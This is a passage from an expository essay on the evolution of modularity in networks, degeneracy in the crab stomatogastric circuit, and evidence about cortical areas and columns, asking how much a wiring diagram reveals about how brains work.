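The comparison with brains is limited because Thompson's circuits evolved in one corner of one chip, while a genome has to build a working brain in many different bodies. Natural selection therefore cannot rely on the quirks of a single body. Thompson proposed similarly selecting circuits that work on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and voltages. That should remove any dependence on one chip's peculiarities, but the circuits could still depend on effects that all the chips share, such as coupling between neighbouring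 cells. Learning also adjusts each brain to its particular cells, much as selection fitted Thompson's circuit to its corner of the chip. A copy of an individual brain might therefore need details that a general model of the species could leave out.

### A measure of modularity

Thompson was not surprised that his circuit had no obvious modules, since nothing in the procedure favoured them. The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* describes the general puzzle that evolutionary algorithms usually produce messy designs, while biology looks modular. Protein subunits, for example, can keep their functions when biologists fuse them to other proteins. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reports modularity at every scale from proteins to ecosystems.

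To compare networks, researchers often use Q, a measure associated with the physicist Mark Newman. It asks whether more connections fall inside the proposed modules than chance would put there:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside a module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to that module's nodes. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the module if someone joined all the ends at random.

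Take two triangles joined by one extra connection. There are 7 connections and so 14 ends. Each triangle contains 3 connections and has 7 of the ends, which gives

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

If one of the two linking nodes moves to the other group, Q falls to 0.12. If the whole network counts as one module, Q is 0. Researchers normally search for the division with the highest Q and report that value.

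Q can also be high in a network that has no modules in any useful sense. A plain chain of eight nodes has 7 connections, like the triangles, and cutting it in the middle gives the same score. Cutting it into pieces of three, two and three nodes gives a higher score, 0.38. So a rise in Q may partly mean that a network has become sparser, and it helps to check separately whether the proposed modules do different jobs.

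### Goals that change

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, got modules by changing the task during evolution. They switched repeatedly between goals that combined the same sub-goals in different ways. One of their logic goals was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The alternative goal had OR in place of AND. As a control, they ran the same kind of algorithm with a goal that never changed, and it produced circuits without clear modules. The circuits that evolved under switching goals were modular and adapted quickly after each switch.

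This works because the goals share sub-goals. If one part of a circuit computes X XOR Y and another computes Z XOR W, a small change where their outputs are combined is enough to satisfy the new goal. A circuit without separate parts may need rewiring throughout to meet the same goal. Lineages with separate parts recover sooner after each switch, so they leave more descendants. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the effect, and the faster evolution that comes with it, in a model simple enough to solve with algebra.

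It is less clear how often such goals occur in nature. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence that changing goals favor modules in nature. But the genes that divide an insect embryo into segments also form a robust module, even though the embryo always needs segments. Changing goals also do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts whose target pattern of gene activity kept alternating because of parasites. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest.

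### Connections that carry a cost

Neuroscientists have long suspected that clusters have a cause other than changing goals. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and signals take time to cross them. Selection to reduce these demands might therefore produce clusters as a side effect. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, using simulated networks and a task that Kashtan and Alon had also used.

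The task uses an artificial retina of eight pixels. Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, and so do slightly different patterns on the right four. A network receives each of the 256 possible images and has to output whether both sides contain an object. It can do this by classifying each side separately and then combining the two results, but the task doesn't require it to.

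Clune and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations and repeated each experiment 50 times. In one version, selection favored only correct answers. In the other, it also favored networks with a lower summed squared connection length, but this criterion applied to only a randomly chosen quarter of comparisons. Median modularity (Q) was 0.18 with selection for performance alone and 0.42 when selection also favored shorter connections.

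The networks penalized for connections had fewer of them, so part of the difference in Q may be the effect that gives a chain a high Q. Clune and colleagues also found that randomly generated networks tend to score higher on Q if they would incur a low penalty. Their checks on what the parts did are therefore more convincing than Q. The best division put the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with a penalty and in none of the runs without one. In 39 per cent of the runs with a penalty, they could find one node whose output always matched the answer to the left-hand question and another that did the same for the right-hand question. They never found such a pair in the runs without a penalty. Still, many of the penalized networks did not divide the work this clearly.

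Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Replacing the penalty on connections with a random number did not produce modules, so a second target for selection is not enough. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one did not produce them either. Modules did evolve when the penalty counted connections instead of measuring their length, and also when the positions of the inputs were shuffled (Q = 0.35).

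Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks that performed perfectly existed across the whole range, including many with high connection costs and little modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore need not favour modules. Among the perfect performers below a certain connection cost, those with lower costs were more modular.

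They then changed the question to whether *either* side contained an object. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the change was reversed, adapting took 12 generations with the cost and about 220 without it. The team also ran the changing-goals procedure on the retina task. At its most effective, it produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did with a fixed goal. The two together produced more than either did alone.

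Clune and colleagues also tried a task with no natural division, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than before. Clusters in a brain's wiring diagram may thus be a sign of economical wiring and need not mark separate functions.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, extended the result to modules that contain smaller modules. Their networks became both modular and hierarchical when there was a connection cost, but did not become hierarchical without one, even on hierarchical tasks. This supports Simon's expectation, though through a different mechanism from the one in his watchmaker parable.

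### Other causes, and work since 2024

Modules can also arise because of how mutation works. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, compared two kinds of mutation: adding a random number to the strength of a connection, and multiplying the strength by a random number. Multiplying led to modules when the task itself was modular, but adding seldom did. Multiplying lets weak connections stay weak. If a connection has strength 0.01, multiplying it by 1.5 leaves it negligible, whereas adding 0.1 makes it eleven times as strong. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that in simulated gene networks, sparseness (having few connections) strengthened the modularity that other mechanisms produced.

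More recent studies mostly train networks instead of evolving them. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) gave artificial neurons positions in space and constrained their connections based on those positions. The same form of modularity appeared regardless of the task, both in networks that send spikes and in networks whose neurons have continuous levels of activity. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) had networks learn the positions themselves and varied how strongly training penalised connections. Modularity kept rising with the penalty only in the network that penalised longer connections more heavily. In the others, it peaked at a weaker penalty.

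*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) proposes noise as a cause of modularity. Networks trained on modular tasks developed non-modular solutions when their neurons had no noise or noise of constant size. Modules appeared when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in many models of real neurons. The paper turns this noise into a training penalty equal to a neuron's activity multiplied by the squared strength of its outgoing connections. This closely resembles a penalty for using connections, so noise and pressure to limit wiring may be more similar causes than they first appear.

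*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) reports the result that fits least well with wiring cost as a cause of modularity. The study evolved reservoir networks, in which training normally adjusts only the output connections, to predict a chaotic system. The successful networks all had modularity within a narrow range, and selection then found the networks in that range with the lowest wiring cost. Reducing wiring cost had made networks more modular on the retina task, but it did not do so here. Wiring cost is well supported as one cause of modules, but how much it contributes seems to depend on the task and the kind of network.

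### Alon's network motifs

Alon, a systems biologist, has also argued that cells reuse a small number of connection patterns, called network motifs, each with a characteristic function. A motif connects a few nodes and occurs much more often than it would in a randomised version of the same network. If Alon is right, a biologist who understands one instance of a motif can recognise it elsewhere, as Lazebnik's engineer recognises an amplifier. Motifs also appeared in Kashtan and Alon's networks when the goals shared sub-goals.

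A common example is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. After X becomes active, the amount of Y rises as

Y(t) = Yₘₐₓ (1 − e^(−αt))

where α is the rate at which Y is lost. Z starts when Y reaches a threshold K, after a delay of

(1/α) × ln[ Yₘₐₓ / (Yₘₐₓ − K) ]

If K is half the maximum, the delay equals Y's half-life. This delay lets the loop filter out brief signals. For example, if the half-life is 30 minutes, a 10-minute signal has no effect on Z. There is no such delay when X stops, and Z stops immediately.

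The best reply is that a pattern can be common even if selection never favoured its function. Suppose gene X regulates both itself and Z, and an accident duplicates X. The two copies now regulate each other and Z. If one copy later loses its effect on the other, a feed-forward loop remains, even though selection never favoured it as a filter. Short wiring can have a similar effect in nervous systems. If two neurons both lie close to a third, they are probably close to each other, so triangles of connections will be common in any network where most connections are short. A comparison with randomised networks that ignores distance will make those triangles seem unexpectedly common.

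The same pattern can also serve different functions. If Z needs only one of X and Y, the same three arrows delay switching off instead of switching on. The strongest evidence for Alon's case therefore comes from measuring what a particular loop does in living cells, as his group did with the genes bacteria use to digest the sugar arabinose. Counting patterns in a connectome provides much weaker evidence.

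### From small logic tasks to brains

The networks in the retina experiment had at most 23 nodes, and Clune and colleagues chose a task that divides neatly in two. Brains have far more neurons, and no one knows how many of their tasks divide like that. But the conditions that produced modules plausibly apply to brains too. Animals' environments change but keep posing some of the same problems, and Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep their total wiring length low.

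*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, however, draws on earlier work showing that biological networks use more wiring than they would if rearranged to minimize it, largely because they retain a small but important set of long-distance connections. These connections are like the telephone wires that Simon worried about, because strong links between distant clusters can undo near-decomposability even when most connections are local.

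Natural selection never favoured brains for being easy to understand, and a division into parts that reduces wiring may not be easy for a neuroscientist to interpret.

The simulated experiments don't test for separable levels either, because every node follows a fixed equation, with no underlying physics for selection to exploit. Thompson's circuit had real physics, but selection didn't penalize its connections. Brains have real physics and evolved under a penalty for connections, so they could have well-separated regions and still depend, inside each region, on physical details that a wiring diagram leaves out.

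## The small circuit that drives a crab's stomach

Biologists can find out how much a wiring diagram leaves out by studying a nervous system whose wiring they already know. They often use the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 25 to 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. It produces a slow gastric mill rhythm, which chews food, and a faster pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters the chewed food. Biologists can recognise the same neurons from one animal to the next. They can also move the ganglion and its neighbours to a dish of saline, where, according to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, the circuits keep running much as they do in the animal.

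### How the pyloric rhythm arises

The core of the pyloric circuit consists of one anterior burster neuron (AB), two pyloric dilators (PD), one lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and a few pyloric neurons (PY). They fire in bursts, in the order PD, LP, PY. Every chemical synapse among them is inhibitory, so a burst in one neuron delays the next neuron's burst, and the order comes from how quickly each neuron recovers.

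AB bursts on its own. Electrical connections make the two PD neurons burst with it, and together the three act as a pacemaker. Their burst silences LP and PY. While LP and PY are silent, channels open in their membranes that let positive charge in. When the pacemaker's burst ends, this current helps LP and PY fire bursts, an effect called rebound.

LP rebounds before PY because LP gets most of its inhibition from AB, whose synapses act fast, while PY gets most of its inhibition from PD, whose synapses wear off slowly. When PY fires, it inhibits LP and helps to end LP's burst. Then the pacemaker fires again and silences both.

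Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, used recordings of this rhythm from 99 lobsters. On average, a cycle lasted 1.5 seconds. The PD burst took up the first 0.6 seconds, LP started at 0.8 seconds and PY at 1.1.

So far the circuit looks much like something an engineer might have built. Each neuron has a job, and someone who studied only the pacemaker could predict roughly how fast the whole circuit runs. But this explanation leaves out how strong the synapses have to be and what mix of channels each neuron needs.

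### Twenty million model circuits

Neuroscientists often assumed that these quantities must have specific values for a circuit to work. Prinz and colleagues tested this with computer models. They merged AB and the PD neurons into a single model neuron and represented all the PY neurons with another, which left three neurons and seven synapses. Each model neuron had eight conductances, each measuring how easily current flows through one kind of channel.

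They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons. The four synapses onto the pacemaker and LP could each have five strengths, and the three onto PY could have six. The strengths ran from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough for a synapse to more or less dictate the receiving neuron's voltage. The number of possible circuits was

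5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

The team simulated all of them, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

About four million circuits, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with the lobster recordings. They kept only the circuits in which every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the original total.

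These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses had every strength tested across these circuits, including zero. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

This is a clear case of degeneracy, and it makes the circuit hard to identify from its behaviour. Prinz and colleagues picked one successful circuit of medium speed and found 633 others that matched all 15 of its features to within 10 per cent. A biologist who knew the wiring diagram and had recorded that rhythm to the same precision would still have 633 candidates, and testing more finely spaced synapse strengths would have produced more.

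Prinz and colleagues also show the reverse, in five circuits whose neurons differ but whose corresponding synapses have the same strengths. One produces a good pyloric rhythm and another fires in the wrong order. In a third, LP fires steadily while the other neurons stay silent. A perfect map of the connections, including the strength of every synapse, would therefore not have been enough to predict what these circuits do.

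Prinz and colleagues had already selected neurons with suitable bursting and rebound, so the figure of 2.2 per cent is not the chance that a random circuit would work. They also tested each circuit under only one set of conditions, and acknowledged that a circuit that has to work under many might have less freedom to vary. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Their objection is fair, because the simulations show that many solutions exist but not that different animals use different ones.

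### Differences between real crabs

Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, looked for such differences in wild crabs caught in the Atlantic and recorded the pyloric rhythm in 69 of them. The period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but the relative timing of the bursts hardly varied. If one crab's cycle was twice as long as another's, its LP burst started about twice as late.

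The underlying synapses and membrane currents varied much more than the relative timing. In a smaller group of crabs, the standard deviation of synaptic strength was about a third of the average for the synapse from AB to LP, and about two fifths for the synapse from PD to LP. One of LP's membrane currents varied almost sixfold.

Some of this variation could have been measurement error, but comparing the two PD neurons in each crab is a way to check. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports how active the gene for one channel was in each of them. The activity varied three- to fourfold from crab to crab but closely matched between the two neurons of the same crab. Random error would have made those two differ too.

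There are two ways a crab could tolerate such variation. The quantity may not matter much, or a change in something else may make up for it. Goaillard and colleagues found signs of compensation. Crabs with a strong AB synapse onto LP tended to have a weak PD synapse, with a correlation of −0.46. The standard deviations were 32 and 23 nanosiemens. If the two had varied independently, the standard deviation of their total would have been

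√(32² + 23²) ≈ 39

but the measured value was only 29. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The team calculated the two strengths by splitting one combined measurement, so an error that made one too large would have made the other too small.

A second correlation doesn't have that problem. A strong PD synapse delays LP's burst. Crabs with a strong PD synapse also tended to have more of the current that varied sixfold, and that current makes LP easier to excite. Goaillard and colleagues suggest that the extra current partly cancels the delay. They also warn that such correlations may be a by-product of how cells make channels and may not be necessary for the rhythm.

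*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022) supports the other explanation. It reports that the quantities that most affect timing varied least between animals. So crabs do not seem free to vary everything, just as nearly all the successful model circuits needed a weak synapse from LP to PY. Each explanation is probably right for some quantities, but one could not tell from a list of average values which explanation applies to which quantity.

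### Why the average crab may not work

Averaging accurate measurements from different animals can also produce a model that fails. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two conductances is 12. One crab has conductances of 2 and 6, another has 6 and 2, and both circuits work. A modeller who averages the two crabs gets 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so the model doesn't work.

If the rule had been that the two conductances must add up to 8, the average would have worked. The trouble comes from the shape of the rule. For two crabs with conductances (a, b) and (b, a), the product of the averages is

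((a + b)/2)² = ab + (a − b)²/4

The error, (a − b)²/4, grows with the square of the difference between the two conductances.

The same thing happens in realistic models of neurons. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) starts with measurements from 22 crabs, in which three potassium conductances of the same identified neuron varied by factors of about three to four. The team then built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike in each burst. A model neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

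To fire a second spike, a neuron needs a large potassium conductance to reset it after the first and a large sodium conductance to start the next, so nearly all the one-spike neurons were low in one or both. The average neuron had enough of each to fire again. Golowasch and colleagues also tried 500 random neurons within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 per cent fired one spike per burst.

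Averaging worked for the model neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst, but a modeller cannot tell whether it will work from the average and spread of each conductance alone. If one laboratory measures the sodium conductance in some crabs and another measures the potassium conductance in others, nobody can tell from their data how the two are related. Golowasch and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several quantities together in the same animal.

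### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

Even within one crab, the relevant values change from hour to hour because of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses respond. Some reach the ganglion in the blood, and nerve fibres from neighbouring ganglia release others.

*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* reports that the pyloric rhythm often became very slow or stopped when experimenters cut the nerves that carry those fibres. In one example, the cycle lengthened from about 1.6 to 2.4 seconds. The experimenters then added a single neuropeptide, a small protein-like modulator. Without any change in the wiring, the gastric mill rhythm started, and a neuron called LPG, which had been bursting only in time with the pyloric rhythm, began to burst in time with both.

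Such switching makes it hard to divide the ganglion into a chewing module and a filtering module. LPG's membership in each depends on which chemicals are present, whereas a radio's amplifier does not become part of the tuner when someone changes the station. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* adds that the mixture of hormones in the blood can change with an animal's behavioural state. A connectome does not show any of this, and signalling outside synapses causes a similar problem in the worm.

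Modulators may also help different circuits behave alike. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that moderate concentrations of modulators acting together made the pyloric rhythm more similar from crab to crab. Part of the variation biologists see in a dish could therefore arise because the modulators that normally reduce it have been removed.

### What heat and acid reveal

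Crabs cannot regulate their body temperature, so the ganglion has to work in both warm and cold water. *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature* reports that warming ganglia from 11 to 21 °C sped up the rhythm by a factor of about 1.75, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle. When the experimenters used caesium to block one of the currents that flow after inhibition, the same warming sped up the rhythm by a factor of only about 1.35, and LP's burst moved earlier in the cycle. A model without this current might be tuned to match a crab at 11 °C and still be inaccurate at 21 °C.

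The neuroscientist Eve Marder, whose laboratory produced much of the work on this ganglion, has studied the limits of this robustness. Hampton, Kedia and Marder warmed ganglia in normal, acidic and alkaline saline until the rhythm became disorganised, which they call a crash (*Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, 2024). The three groups behaved similarly until they were close to crashing, but the rhythm crashed at a lower temperature in strongly acidic or alkaline saline. Testing one stress at a time can therefore overestimate what an animal will survive in the sea, where several conditions may change together.

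In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (2018), Marder reports that all the animals coped remarkably well with large disturbances, but that extreme ones exposed differences in their underlying parameters. Biologists can therefore use extreme disturbances to tell similar circuits apart. In the toy case, if heat adds 1 to the first conductance, the crab with conductances of 2 and 6 goes from a product of 12 to 18, while the crab with 6 and 2 goes from 12 to 14. Someone who measured only the products before and after warming could work out both conductances. But the choice of disturbance matters. If heat doubled the first conductance instead, both products would rise to 24 and the measurements would not distinguish the two crabs.

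For this reason, *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* proposes fitting detailed models to a circuit's behaviour under many conditions. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses machine learning to estimate the whole range of parameter values that fit a recording, instead of a single best set. Its version of the pyloric model has 31 parameters. By comparison, Goaillard and colleagues measured two synapses, one modulated current and the activity of six channel genes, and not all of these in every crab.

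The parameters that a connectome leaves out may matter most. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that model pyloric circuits tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. Electron microscopes can show synapses and give some idea of their size, but they don't show how many channels of each kind a neuron has.

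How much of this detail a copy needs depends on its purpose. A copy of a particular crab's ganglion should speed up, respond to hormones and crash when the original does, so it needs parameters from that crab, measured directly or inferred from many experiments. For a working pyloric rhythm alone, any of the 452,516 successful model circuits would do. If any steady rhythm will do, a programmer can write one in a single line of code, as Byrnes points out in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*.

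## The cerebral cortex: specialised areas, repeated columns and the Blue Brain model

Biologists can identify every neuron in the crab's ganglion individually, but they cannot hope to do so in the human cerebral cortex, a folded sheet two to four millimetres thick with about 16 billion neurons. Anyone who wants to reverse-engineer the cortex has to work with larger parts, and neuroscientists have proposed two kinds. Many hold that the cortex consists of areas that do different jobs, such as detecting movement or recognising faces. Some also hold that it repeats one small circuit across the sheet. Both could be true, because areas with different jobs could be built from the same circuit, but the evidence for specialised areas is much better than for a repeated circuit.

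### Areas with different jobs

In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, L.M., who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of the back of her brain. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it, so she could not tell when to stop. She could still see colours and recognise objects.

A single case like this might only mean that seeing movement is hard and that damage impairs the hardest task first. Neurologists therefore look for pairs of patients with opposite losses. After damage to the underside of the temporal lobe, some people cannot recognise faces but can still recognise most objects. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, C.K., who had great trouble recognising ordinary objects after a head injury but recognised upright faces normally.

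Such pairs can mislead, as the microprocessor lesions did when they made general-purpose transistors look specialised for one game. C.K. and patients with the opposite deficit show that recognising faces depends on something that recognising objects doesn't need, and vice versa, but they don't show what those things do.

Stimulation gives more direct evidence. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through electrodes that surgeons had placed in a man's brain to locate the source of his epilepsy. Two of the electrode sites, in a region called the fusiform gyrus, responded more strongly to faces than to other things. When Parvizi turned on the current there, the man said that the doctor's face had turned into somebody else's. Objects in the room changed much less, and he noticed nothing when the team only pretended to stimulate him. Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported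 in 2017 that another patient, stimulated at similar sites, saw parts of a face appear on a box and a ball.

When the experimenters applied current to one small region, the person's perception of faces changed. A tuning curve alone could not have shown this effect, because a cell can respond to faces without affecting how the person sees them. The current also spreads along the region's connections, so the result does not prove that the region works alone.

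### What Fodor meant by a module

Psychologists often call such specialised systems modules, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor was mainly describing perception and language processing. His modules deal with one kind of input, work quickly and automatically, and pass on only fairly simple results. He also expected them to have fixed neural machinery and to break down in characteristic ways. Above all, they are informationally encapsulated, which means they cannot draw on most of what the person knows.

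Fodor's favourite illustration was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who measures the lines and finds that they are equal still sees one as longer, because the visual system does not use that knowledge. Fodor thought that reasoning and forming beliefs work differently, since almost anything a person knows can bear on whether a belief is true. He was pessimistic about explaining those abilities.

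Engineers define a module only by how strongly parts interact, so a module need not be limited to one subject. A processor's adder adds prices, pixel positions and temperatures alike, so it fails Fodor's test of dealing with one kind of input, but it is still a good module to an engineer. Conversely, the neurons of a Fodorian module might be scattered among those of other systems, with no boundary along which anyone could cut it out. The Müller-Lyer illusion is therefore not evidence that the cortex has replaceable parts, and Fodor's doubts about reasoning do not prove that the brain areas involved in it are inseparable.

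### One area, many tasks

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has made the best-known case against matching each area to one mental ability. His 2010 article on neural reuse pooled 1,469 brain-imaging experiments from eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, memory, emotion and mathematics. If each area served one ability, it should have been active in only one or two kinds of task. A typical large region was active in nine of the eleven.

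Part of this overlap comes from the size of the regions. When Anderson divided the cortex into nearly a thousand pieces, the average fell to a little over four. Those pieces were still large, and a single point in a brain scan covers several hundred thousand neurons, so separate groups of cells with different jobs could look like one group with many jobs. But the overlap is unlikely to disappear entirely at a finer scale. Anderson's explanation is that evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses, and that a new ability comes mostly from new combinations of old parts.

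Neural reuse is less damaging to reverse engineering than it may seem. Anderson distinguishes what a circuit does from what the brain uses it for. All three video games use the 6502's adder, so a brain scanner for chips would show it active in each. Someone who labelled parts by game would be using the wrong labels, and would mistakenly conclude that the chip had no specialised parts. The cortex may similarly have areas with stable operations that don't correspond to words like "memory" or "emotion". Schierwagen also questions whether psychologists' categories describe real components or are only convenient ways of organising experiments. Neural reuse does rule out a map that assigns one familiar ability to each area.

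Other experiments have tested whether an area's job is fixed from birth. Most sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, a structure beneath it. Mriganka Sur's group operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex on the same side of the brain then received signals from the eyes. Its cells became selective for the orientation of lines, as cells in visual cortex are, although they were arranged in a less orderly way.

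In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets could use these signals to see. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, showing the light only in the part of the visual field handled by the normal side. When they then showed the light in the part handled by the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets stopped responding to lights in that part of the visual field. Their vision there had been less sharp than normal.

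So the input an area receives during development strongly influences its function. This is evidence against genes assigning each area a fixed function, but not against specialisation in the adult, since the rewired cortex had specialised in vision. It also gives some support to the idea that cortical areas share a common circuit, which neuroscientists sometimes cite as a reason to expect a simple learning algorithm. But the poorer maps and blurred vision suggest that auditory and visual cortex differ in more than the inputs they receive.

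### Recordings from 139 mice

Most studies of localisation have looked where the researchers expected to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, instead placed electrodes in a grid across the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and inserted 699 probes, which reached 279 brain areas. The probes recorded 621,733 units, many of which were mixtures of several neurons. Strict checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them in 201 areas.

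In each trial a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a mistake. The patch was sometimes faint and sometimes absent. One side was correct in 80 per cent of trials for a while, then the other side was, so a mouse could do better than chance even when the patch was absent. The mice chose correctly 81 per cent of the time.

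That success rate makes it hard to tell which areas respond to the patch. If an area's cells signalled only which way the mouse was about to turn, a computer could still use them to guess the side of the patch correctly 81 per cent of the time. Meshulam and colleagues therefore also compared trials that differed in only one respect, such as trials in which the patch was on different sides but the mouse made the same choice.

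In this stricter test, 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to the side the patch was on in the first 100 milliseconds. These neurons were most common in the areas that textbooks associate with vision. Signals reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, primary visual cortex after about 42, and some midbrain and hindbrain areas after 100 to 120. Even in visual cortex, no more than about a tenth of neurons responded. This probably understates how visual the area is, because each cell there responds to only a small part of the scene, and many of the recorded cells may have been responding to a part that didn't contain the patch.

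Activity related to the mouse's choice was much more widespread. In the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, 4 per cent of neurons signalled which way it would turn, eight times as many as had responded to the patch. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, and many cortical areas had weaker ones. Wheel speed could be decoded from activity in 163 of the 201 areas. Activity in nearly every area differed between reward and error, though much of this activity followed the rhythm of the mouse's licking and may have had little to do with reward itself. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, by Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), also reports that licking movements could be decoded from more than 20 regions of the mouse brain.

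Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data exclude a model in which only a few brain systems serve a given behaviour. I would conclude more cautiously that the data exclude a model in which only a few systems carry information about the behaviour, since a system can carry that information without helping to produce the behaviour.

Copies of a movement command may reach areas that play no part in choosing the movement. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing some areas with strong decision signals has had little effect on the animal's behaviour. To find out which areas contribute, researchers need to disturb them, as Parvizi did, and nobody has yet done that across a whole brain with the same thoroughness.

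### Mountcastle's column

The idea of a repeated circuit began with recordings that Vernon Mountcastle published in the 1950s, taken from the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the cortex, the cells along its path tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or movement of a joint. The preferred stimulus changed abruptly about every half millimetre when he moved the electrode sideways. He proposed that a vertical column of cells was the cortex's "elementary unit of organization", a phrase that *The life of the cortical column* traces through his later work.

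David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found similar columns in the visual cortex. Cells in one column responded most strongly to lines at the same angle, and the angle shifted from column to column. Wider bands of cells alternated between responding more to the left eye and more to the right. Hubel and Wiesel described a block about two millimetres square, the hypercolumn, which covered every angle for both eyes and so contained everything needed to analyse the lines in one patch of the scene.

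Haueis (2020), in *The Death of the Cortical Column*, divides what many neuroscientists then believed about columns into three claims: columns have definite anatomical boundaries, the cells in a column respond alike, and columns everywhere perform the same computation. The third claim would make a column quite unlike one of Fodor's modules, because the column would perform the same computation whether its input came from the eyes or the skin.

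There is good evidence that cells that respond to similar stimuli often sit together. *Columnar connectome*, a 2019 paper defending columns, points out that researchers have seen them with electrodes, markers of energy use, optical imaging and high-resolution brain scans. Rodents also have clearly visible clusters of cells, called barrels, each responding mainly to one whisker.

The boundaries between Mountcastle's columns have been harder to find, since no gaps are visible under a microscope. He later suggested a smaller unit, the minicolumn, some 30 to 80 micrometres wide, whose cells were supposed to connect strongly up and down and only weakly sideways. But Haueis cites a finding that in cat cortex 92 per cent of the synapses in a minicolumn come from cells more than 100 micrometres away. A unit with so many outside connections is close to the opposite of a module in Simon's sense. *Developing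 Concepts for Neuroscience*, published in 2026, treats such results as evidence that the minicolumn did not solve the boundary problem.

Cells in a column do not always respond alike either. In auditory cortex, researchers found cells in the same column that combined signals from the two ears in different ways. In a visual area that processes motion, the cells' preferred direction of motion changed in an orderly way along some electrode tracks and chaotically along others.

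*The cortical column* (Horton and Adams, 2005) reviewed fifty years of this research and concluded that the column "may have no function". Comparisons between species are a large part of the reason. Macaques, chimpanzees, cats and ferrets have the alternating bands for the left and right eyes, but mice, rabbits and sheep do not. The bands also vary within a species. Among six macaques, their average width along one edge of visual cortex ranged from 395 to 670 micrometres, and some squirrel monkeys have the bands while others lack them. *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns* (Adams and Horton, 2006) describes recordings from nine squirrel monkeys, made to learn what the bands do for vision. Some cells responded to only one eye even where there were no bands.

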